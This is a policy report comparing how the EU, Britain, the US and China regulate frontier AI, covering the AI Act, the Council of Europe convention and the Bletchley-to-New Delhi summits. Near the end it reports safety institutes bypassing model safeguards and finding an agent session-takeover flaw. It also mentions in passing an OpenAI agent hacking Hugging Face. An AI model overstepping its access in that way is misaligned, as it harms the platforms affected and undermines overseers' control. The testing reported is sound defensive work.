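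China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued interim measures on public generative AI services jointly with six other government bodies. Content must uphold "core socialist values" and not incite people to overthrow the state. An April draft would have required all generated content to be true and accurate, a standard no language model could have met. The final version calls for providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempts companies that develop models without offering them to the public.

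The table shows the position at the end of 2023.

| | EU | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Statute, agreed politically but not yet in force | Principles without legal force, alongside existing law | Executive order based on an existing law, plus general consumer and civil rights law | Binding regulations |
| **What triggers a duty** | Offering a model in the EU, with more duties above 10^25 operations | A use that existing law already covers | Training above 10^26 operations, or breaking existing law | Offering a service to the public |
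| **Who enforces it** | European Commission | Existing regulators | Commerce Department; FTC and other agencies | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
| **What companies disclose** | Technical documents, a summary of training data and, for the largest models, risks and serious incidents | Nothing specific to AI models | Training plans, security measures and test results | A security assessment and details of the algorithm, for services that could influence public opinion |

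### One model under all four regimes

Suppose a Californian company trains a chatbot called Heron with 3 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and wants to offer it to the public in all four markets. Suppose also that each government fully applies the rules it had adopted or agreed on by the end of 2023.

In the United States, the company has nothing to report under the executive order, because training Heron took less than a third of the computation that triggers the reporting requirement. The company may have promised the White House that it would test the model, and the FTC can act if the company lies to customers about the results.

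Heron is three times over the EU's threshold, so the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the European market. The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that the model is less dangerous than its size suggests. The company must also test Heron for serious risks and reduce them, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Like every provider of a general-purpose model, it needs technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

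In Britain, Heron's size does not change the company's legal duties. The company has to obey data protection and consumer law, as it would with any other product, but does not have to tell anyone that the model exists.

China's regulators do not look at training compute either. They require a security assessment and an algorithm filing before the launch, because a popular chatbot can influence public opinion. Many of their questions concern politics. Under a technical standard published in February 2024, providers are to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and check that the model refuses at least 95% of those it should refuse. In practice the company would probably stay out of China, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

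The mismatch changes with the size of the model and with what the company does with it.

| Model | EU | Britain | US executive order | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 operations, public chatbot | Documents, copyright policy and data summary | No AI-specific duty | No report | Assessment and filing |
| 3 × 10^25 operations, public chatbot (Heron) | The same, plus notification, risk tests, security and incident reports | No AI-specific duty | No report | Assessment and filing |
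| 3 × 10^26 operations, for internal research only | Few or no duties until release | No AI-specific duty | Report to the Commerce Department | None |

American officials would therefore have heard about a very large model that nobody outside the company could use, and European officials about smaller ones already on sale. But Epoch AI estimates that no model released before Trump revoked the order had passed the American threshold.

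Some evidence could have served more than one regime. If Heron had been large enough to fall under both the European and American rules, its developer could have sent Brussels and Washington the results of the same careful test of whether it helped novices make a pathogen. China's political tests would have been useless to both, because passing them would have shown that a chatbot avoided subjects that Europeans and Americans have a right to discuss.

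### The dispute over foundation models in November 2023

EU members nearly failed to agree on common rules for foundation models, even though they share a parliament, a court and a single market. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to impose duties on all foundation models. By October, negotiators were discussing a tiered system with stricter duties for the most powerful ones. On 10 November, France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for foundation models, and the talks broke down.

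In a joint paper a few days later, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would have to publish basic information about their models but would at first face no penalties for breaking a code. The governments argued that the law should regulate how people use models, because the risk comes from use. France and Germany also had young companies to protect, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which had both lobbied against strict rules.

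MEPs answered that only the developer can fix some problems. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model has no access to the training data and usually cannot retrain the model to remove a dangerous ability. If the law applied only to uses, that firm would be liable for faults it could not see or repair. I find this the better argument for frontier models, because their most feared abilities, such as helping to make weapons, do not depend on any particular product.

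The talks resumed on 6 December and ended late on 8 December with a compromise. All providers of general-purpose models would have transparency duties, and providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations would also have to manage systemic risks. Companies could use a code of practice to show compliance, but the duties were legally binding and the Commission could fine companies that broke them. The threshold also helped settle the dispute because the heaviest duties did not yet apply to Mistral or Aleph Alpha. The three 2023 models that Epoch AI puts at or above the threshold were all American.

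The US government could not have agreed to the same compromise because no law let Biden fine a developer for failing to assess a model's risks. The EU had barely reached that compromise and was not going to renegotiate it to match an executive order.

### Shared terms and technical standards

The EU and the United States could work on these differences in the Trade and Technology Council, which they had set up in 2021 for regular meetings between ministers and officials. In December 2022 the council adopted a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI that covered shared definitions, cooperation on international standards, and common ways to monitor and measure AI risks.

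In May 2023, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council published a first list of 65 terms. A shared vocabulary helps because two regulators cannot accept the same test of "robustness" if they define the word differently. But each side still wrote its own legal definitions for its own purposes. A model trained on DNA with 10^24 operations would have been reportable under Biden's order but would probably have been too specialised to count as general-purpose in Europe. A chatbot with seven billion parameters could be a general-purpose model in Europe but fall below the "tens of billions" in the American definition.

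In May 2023, ministers at the EU-US Trade and Technology Council announced that they would draft a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, and that work soon moved to the G7. The Trade and Technology Council could not change EU or US law. It published a longer list of AI terms in April 2024, at its last meeting before Trump returned to office.

International technical standards gave countries a way to cooperate without adopting identical laws. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and keeping records. World Trade Organization rules already require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

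European law gives standards a particularly strong role. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one the EU has formally listed for the purpose, gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it complies with the matching part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 for standards on high-risk systems. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet asked for any on general-purpose models.

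European officials could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because it helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives as well as to other people, while the AI Act requires companies to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Better drafting alone would not solve the problem. Engineers can agree on how to measure the share of dangerous questions a model answers, but a standards committee has no democratic mandate to decide what share is acceptable.

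In *Allies and partners*, Scott and Pan (2026) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, still see standards as the best route. They recommend that the United States take its new work on standards for AI agents to ISO and share the results of its model tests with other governments. They also see US and allied policies growing more alike, mainly because Europe and others have turned from writing new rules to seeking economic growth. That makes conflicts between laws less likely because there are fewer rules to reconcile. But they report that allies have become warier of depending on American technology, so allies may not adopt a standard that looks designed to help American exporters.

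### A treaty that leaves room for different laws

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, by contrast started with binding law. It set up a committee in 2019 to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible, and a second committee began drafting one in 2022. According to the Council of Europe, its 46 members negotiated with the EU, observers including the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico, and six other countries: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. China did not take part.

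The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires the states that ratify it to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to:

- require assessments of the risks to these values, and measures to reduce them
- have enough information recorded about AI systems for people to challenge decisions made with them
- give people a way to complain to an authority
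- have people told when they are dealing with a machine
- consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium.

The convention has no compute threshold and no special duties for frontier models. The Council of Europe calls the convention technology-neutral and says this will help it last. Leaving out a threshold avoids putting a number in the treaty that could become outdated, but it also means the convention could not settle whether Heron's developer should report at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

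The hardest dispute was over whether the convention should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to bind public authorities and let each state decide whether to extend it to business. Several other non-EU countries, including Britain and Canada, reportedly took a similar view. The European Commission wanted companies covered because the AI Act applied to them anyway and European firms would otherwise face stricter rules than their competitors.

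The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other private activity, negotiators let each state choose between applying the convention's obligations directly and taking "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. Each state has to declare its choice.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations on how the treaty's obligations will apply to private companies. Norway will apply them directly, and the EU will do so through the AI Act and other existing law. Ukraine is following the same treaty but chose other measures without specifying them, so companies cannot learn from its declaration what they must do.

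Negotiators also agreed on broad exemptions. States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a frontier model is research and development, so in most cases the convention would apply only once someone tested the model on the public or put it to use.

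### Criticism and the reply to it

Dozens of civil society groups objected to both compromises in an open letter in January 2024. They wanted equal rules for companies and public bodies and no blanket exemption for national security. They also objected to being excluded from the meetings where governments had drafted the text since early 2023. The reported reason for the exclusion was that American officials did not want to reveal their negotiating positions to outsiders. The Council of Europe says that 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry took an active part. Both accounts can be true, since these groups could comment and attend the full sessions but were excluded from much of the drafting.

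The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warned in March 2024 that the treaty's text was so general that countries would apply it in different ways. In April, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly regretted that the treaty did not treat public and private bodies alike.

Defenders of the compromise answer that states may choose only how to address the risks that private companies create. A state that takes other measures must still address those risks in keeping with the treaty's purpose and the state's existing human rights obligations. A stricter text would also have had fewer signatories, and the United States, where most frontier developers were based, probably would not have signed.

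The reply is correct about the wording, but it relies on somebody checking whether a state's measures are adequate. A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the same governments, does this and can issue findings and recommendations, but it cannot fine a state. People cannot take a case to the European Court of Human Rights for a breach of this convention alone. A government that cited its companies' voluntary promises as "appropriate measures" might therefore face little more than difficult questions.

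### Signatures without ratifications

The Council of Europe adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe's Framework Convention* lists ten signatories on the first day: the EU, the United States, Britain, Israel, Norway, Iceland, Georgia, Moldova, Andorra and San Marino. Ursula von der Leyen responded to the news by saying "Europe's AI Act is going global". This was an overstatement, since no other signatory had agreed to adopt the AI Act or anything like it.

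As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the treaty, with Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine and Uruguay among the later ones. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 members. Of the Council of Europe's 19 other members, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have signed for themselves.

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 and is the only signatory to have done so. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of which must be member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, three of them from members. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would not be in force before April 2027. Until it is in force, no signatory has to carry out its obligations, though each is expected not to undermine its purpose.

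The European Union, the first party to the convention, has the least to change because its AI Act already covers most of what the convention requires. The convention would require more changes in a country without an AI law, but no such country has ratified it.

### Why the United States rarely ratifies treaties like this

After the United States signs the treaty, the president sends it to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee examines it and may attach conditions. Before the president can ratify it, two-thirds of the senators present must approve it, or 67 if all 100 attend. Biden's party had 51 senators in 2023 and 2024, counting its independent allies, so he would have needed at least 16 Republicans.

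Getting the US Senate's consent to a treaty is hard, even when the treaty would require little change in the United States. The UN convention on the rights of disabled people was modelled partly on American law, and its supporters said that ratifying it would require no new legislation. The president and prominent Republicans backed it. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour, five votes short of the two-thirds majority required.

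Biden did not send the AI convention to the Senate before he left office. Presidents can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires by making an executive agreement, if they already have the legal power to carry it out. This would have been of limited use for frontier AI in 2023, because Biden could have promised other governments that he would collect reports from developers, but not that he would keep unsafe models off the market. Congress can also approve an international agreement by an ordinary majority in both houses, as it often does for trade. This would be easier to pass in the Senate, where it would need 51 votes instead of 67, but it would also need the approval of the House of Representatives.

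Foreign negotiators know that they can write either a weak text that an American president can carry out alone or a stronger one that the United States will probably sign but never ratify. The Council of Europe weakened its treaty to keep the United States involved, but the United States still has not ratified it.

### The AI Act in force

The AI Act became law in the summer of 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. This training threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk, so the basic duties apply to many developers besides those at the frontier.

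The code of practice that grew out of the 2023 compromise appeared in July 2025, about two months late. Independent experts wrote it after consulting around a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter is for providers whose models pose systemic risks. The safety chapter names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it.

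The code is much more specific than the G7's, especially on reporting incidents. A developer has two days to tell the AI Office about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure linked to its model, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of the model's weights, and ten days for a death.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show in another way that it complies with the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code went further than the Act. Even signatories lack complete legal certainty because, according to the European Parliament's briefing, only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity.

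For the first year that the duties applied, the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

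The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes that the office had been very cooperative until then and now expected companies to have their documents ready. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk how they met their additional duties.

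It is doubtful that the office can make full use of its powers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, a few days after an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and the office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. But the companies it supervises still know far more about their models than it does.

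The EU has delayed other parts of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the regulation, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. It moved the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and it added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic, and that the EU has gained time without fixing the law's excessive requirements for high-risk systems.

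The part of the Act that France, Germany and Italy tried to keep out in 2023 is therefore in force, while much of what they were willing to accept has been delayed.

### Britain without an AI law

Britain's Labour government came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models. It repeatedly delayed the bill and had not introduced one by the end of 2025. Press reports linked the delay partly to ministers' wish to stay aligned with the Trump administration. The approach set out in the Conservatives' white paper therefore remained in place. Britain has signed the Council of Europe convention, which it could probably implement through existing law on data protection, equality and human rights.

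### American states and the fight over federal law

After Trump revoked Biden's order, American states began to write AI rules that Congress had not passed. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's law, signed in September 2025, came first. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the revoked order. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, much less than the European maximum.

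At 3 × 10^25 operations, Heron would still have to meet the EU's strictest duties and none of California's. For larger models, the laws are now more alike than in 2023, because both require developers to write a safety framework and report serious incidents. One document could largely satisfy both, although no agreement between the EU and California requires either to accept it.

Technology companies and the Trump administration object that 50 states could produce 50 different laws. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He could not cancel these laws himself, because only Congress, or a court applying the Constitution or federal law, can override a state's law.

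Members of Congress then looked for a compromise in which a federal standard would replace the state ones:

- In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
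- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws but would require AI companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm. It would let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The Senate draft would give the government the power that Biden implied in 2023 when he used the word "prove". It would also give American diplomats a statute to cite in negotiations, which they have not had under Biden or Trump.

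Democrats made large gains in the November 2026 midterm elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mix of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard and bring the United States closer to Europe. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that this leaves room only for light regulation.

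## The Bletchley Park summit and its successors

In March 2023 Britain decided against an AI law, so Rishi Sunak's main contribution to governing frontier AI that year was a summit. He sought Joe Biden's backing for it in Washington in June and held it on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the estate north of London where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. The governments he invited had very different AI laws, or none, and could not have settled those differences in two days, so Sunak asked them only to agree on what the dangers were and to start testing models for them.

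### A small meeting about two kinds of risk

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guide to the meeting, focuses on two risks: misuse, for example to get help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems that are not aligned with people's intentions. The guide leaves bias, misinformation and mass automation to national governments and to forums already working on them, such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7.

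Officials planned for about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused, but about 150 came, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They included ministers, researchers, company executives, a few civil society groups, Kamala Harris, Ursula von der Leyen and the UN's António Guterres. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only G7 head of government to attend besides Rishi Sunak, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023).

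More than 100 organisations and experts criticised the guest list and agenda in an open letter two days before the summit. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main British and American trade union federations. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes their description of a "closed door event" focused on remote risks while people were already losing jobs or loans because of an algorithm. They also objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules.

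Before the summit, the British government held events with the Royal Society, the British Academy and others to hear a wider range of views. It also had a fair answer to the complaint about the agenda, since the EU and the Council of Europe were already negotiating laws that covered discrimination by AI. The complaint about who was invited is harder to answer, because the summit's plan for testing models lists ten companies as participants and no union or rights group.

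### Whether to invite China

Members of Sunak's party objected to inviting China. Liz Truss, his predecessor, urged him to reconsider and work with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). The Independent reported that Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, called the invitation "astonishing". Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. A week before the summit, he still could not say for certain that China would attend.

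China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, who shared the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Wu defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, quotes an analyst who took this as a reference to the chip export controls that the United States had tightened on 17 October. Chinese officials attended on both days, but the South China Morning Post reported that they were not invited to a meeting on safety and security risks.

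Truss had argued that "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to anything it agreed at such a summit. This would be a serious objection to a treaty, but it mattered less at Bletchley Park because the declaration committed its signatories to very little, and the testing plan, which involved security and company secrets, did not include China.

### What the declaration says and leaves out

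All 28 countries at the summit and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration covers the most capable general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, so it could apply to a dangerous system for designing viruses.

The signatories recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them, and encouraged these developers to be open about how they measured and controlled dangerous abilities.

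The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies in their own countries. They added that their approaches to policy "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This wording, like similar wording in the G7 code two days earlier, let governments with incompatible laws sign the same document. They also agreed that countries should consider the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation.

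The declaration leaves out most of what a regulator would need:

- a compute threshold, or any other test of which models it covers
- a level of danger at which a developer should hold a model back
- a duty on any company, or a penalty
- a way to check whether a government has done anything
- a position on military AI, or on publishing model weights for anyone to download.

The phrase "existential threats", which Sunak had put his name to in May, does not appear either.

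The declaration mattered mostly because of who signed it. The United States and China both accepted in writing that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, as did countries such as Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia that had no part in the G7's work. Diplomats could cite this acknowledgement in later negotiations. But the declaration did not require any government to change its laws, and the only firm plan was to meet again in 2024.

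### The plan to test models before release

On the second day, a smaller group agreed on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States), the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI.

The plan gives most of the work to the developer's home country. Each government would ensure that outsiders evaluated frontier models developed on its territory, both before and after release. If it could safely share the results, it would then do so with other countries where the developer planned to offer the model. Countries where people use the model would keep the right to protect their own citizens.

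This arrangement could have reduced duplication, since ten governments would not each have to test the same model. It also left the other governments dependent on Washington, because most of the developers were American. The wording is cautious. Governments "recognise their increasing role" in testing, under their own laws, but neither they nor the companies commit to a deadline or to withholding a model until its test results are available.

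British ministers described the outcome more boldly. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they reported a "joint agreement" to test models before and after release, and said companies would support independent evaluation of their next models. A UK government press release called the agreement a move away from leaving companies alone to judge their models' safety. That was the intent, but each company could still decide what to hand over and when.

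Participants discussed stronger measures but left them for later summits. Several wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law eventually. Others suggested that governments should presume some models dangerous until developers had proved them safe, test models during training as well as afterwards, or set limits on how often a system could fail. The presumption of danger would have been close to what Biden described on 30 October, when he said companies would have to "prove" their models were safe.

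Testing began slowly. By the spring of 2024, only Google DeepMind had reportedly given the British testers early access to a model. Anthropic gave them early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, and in August Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving American testers access to major models before and after release.

### Two institutes and a speech at the embassy

Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute a week before the summit. He built it from a government taskforce that already had £100 million and a staff of AI researchers. Its first task was to prepare to assess the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. The United States announced its own institute on 1 November and placed it in the standards agency NIST. The US institute began with much less money, receiving $10 million from Congress in 2024. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, published by the Washington think tank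 CSIS, counts the two institutes among the summit's major tangible results.

Harris announced the American institute at the US embassy in London rather than at Bletchley Park, in a speech that challenged the summit's definition of safety. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons were profound threats that demanded global action. She then described an old man whose health plan drops him because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and a young father imprisoned because facial recognition misidentified him. She argued that each of these felt existential to the person concerned, and that governments should therefore address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

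Vice President Kamala Harris's position was closer to the open letter than to Sunak's agenda. She called the promises American companies had made in July a minimum. She said that some companies put profit first when governments do not regulate them, and asked for legislation. Ten philanthropic foundations had committed $200 million to related work, and 30 countries had joined an American declaration on military AI, a subject the summit had largely avoided.

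Many people saw the timing as a sign of competition for leadership. Anand Menon, who directs a British think tank, told Bloomberg that the United States "definitely cut across the summit". Raimondo told delegates that countries had to work together but "we will compete as nations". Officials on both sides denied any quarrel, and a British official said the United States had told Britain months earlier that it planned its own institute. Britain had limited means to lead in any case. Its AI industry had attracted $4.4 billion of investment the year before, less than a tenth of the American total.

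A second institute was useful, though awkward for Sunak. Britain could not have required an American company to cooperate, and the testing plan made the United States responsible for most frontier developers.

### Seoul and the companies' safety frameworks

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, where sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that four more had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

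The Seoul commitments are more specific than the White House promises. Each company agreed to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, during training
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
3. explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold
4. "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below the threshold
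5. publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

A company might promise not to release a model that gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen. Its testers would compare how novices do with and without the model. If the model helped too much, the company would add safeguards and test again, and it would withhold the model if the safeguards failed. Because the company sets the threshold, chooses the tests and judges the safeguards, a careless developer can keep every promise by writing a framework that demands little.

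*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a safety framework, including all three Chinese companies (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI). The 60% publication rate is better than it looks, because the companies that did publish include most of the leading American developers. But companies can also change their frameworks after publishing them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its framework saying that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

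A dispute over Google shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has kept such promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a document on its safety tests only weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused it of breaking its Seoul commitment to be open about testing, but nobody had the authority to rule on the accusation. Google said it was honouring its commitments, although it had given the model to the British institute only after the public release.

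*Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* reports that 27 countries and the EU also agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, which might cover a model's ability to evade human oversight or to help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Such thresholds would have filled the largest gap in the companies' frameworks, but governments did not produce any in time for the French summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, notes that China took part in Seoul but did not sign.

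### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

Emmanuel Macron dropped "safety" from the title of his meeting of 10 and 11 February 2025, calling it the AI Action Summit. Much of the news from it was about investment in French data centres. About 60 countries, this time including China, signed its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement for different reasons. The US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and warned European governments against regulating too much. Britain, which had started the series of summits, complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security.

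Both returned as signatories at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations signed the summit's declaration. Three more countries joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). All G7 members signed, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports.

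| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Who stayed out | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No country that attended | Severe risks from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Safety frameworks, risk thresholds and innovation |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | United States and Britain | Inclusive and sustainable AI, investment |
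| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations, then 89 countries | Neither the United States nor China | Access to AI, skills, growth and energy |

From Bletchley to New Delhi, the number of signatories tripled while the text about danger shrank. The Bletchley Declaration uses the word "risk" more than a dozen times. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the New Delhi draft that diplomats circulated on 10 February, uses neither "risk" nor "safety". It praises "industry-led voluntary measures" and has a short passage on "security aspects", which survived almost unchanged in the final version. The rest is about subjects such as affordable computing power, research and retraining workers. It refers to a series of voluntary platforms and guides that governments mostly just "take note of".

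The change had causes besides American pressure. India was the first developing country to host the summit, and most of the new signatories have no frontier developers to regulate. Their governments worry more that their people will lack access to good AI, or that it will work badly in their languages. Companies made voluntary promises in New Delhi on multilingual testing. This also matters for safety, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Telugu. The summit was also a large trade event, and Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the accompanying boost in investment at $200 billion.

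Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its aims. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) names reliable and responsible development as one of two priorities, alongside innovation and social progress, so safety may get more attention than it did in New Delhi.

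### What the institutes have tested

The British and American institutes first jointly tested unreleased models in late 2024. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 on biology, cyberattacks and software development. o1 solved 45% of a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, while the best earlier model they compared it with solved 35%. Testers also tried to get around Claude's safeguards and usually succeeded. The institutes published both results some weeks after the companies released the models, and neither could have stopped a release.

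This kind of testing can lead to fixes. In 2025 the American institute found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. British testers found ways around the safeguards against biological misuse in every system they examined, but such workarounds were getting harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find one rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours.

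An international network grew out of the Seoul summit and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have run joint exercises to learn whether different governments can get the same answer from the same test:

- **November 2024:** Several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download, and found that small differences in method changed the scores.
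- **Early 2025:** Testers tried two openly available models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English. AI programs that graded the answers made enough mistakes that people still had to check them.
- **July 2025:** The network turned to AI agents and tested them for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking.

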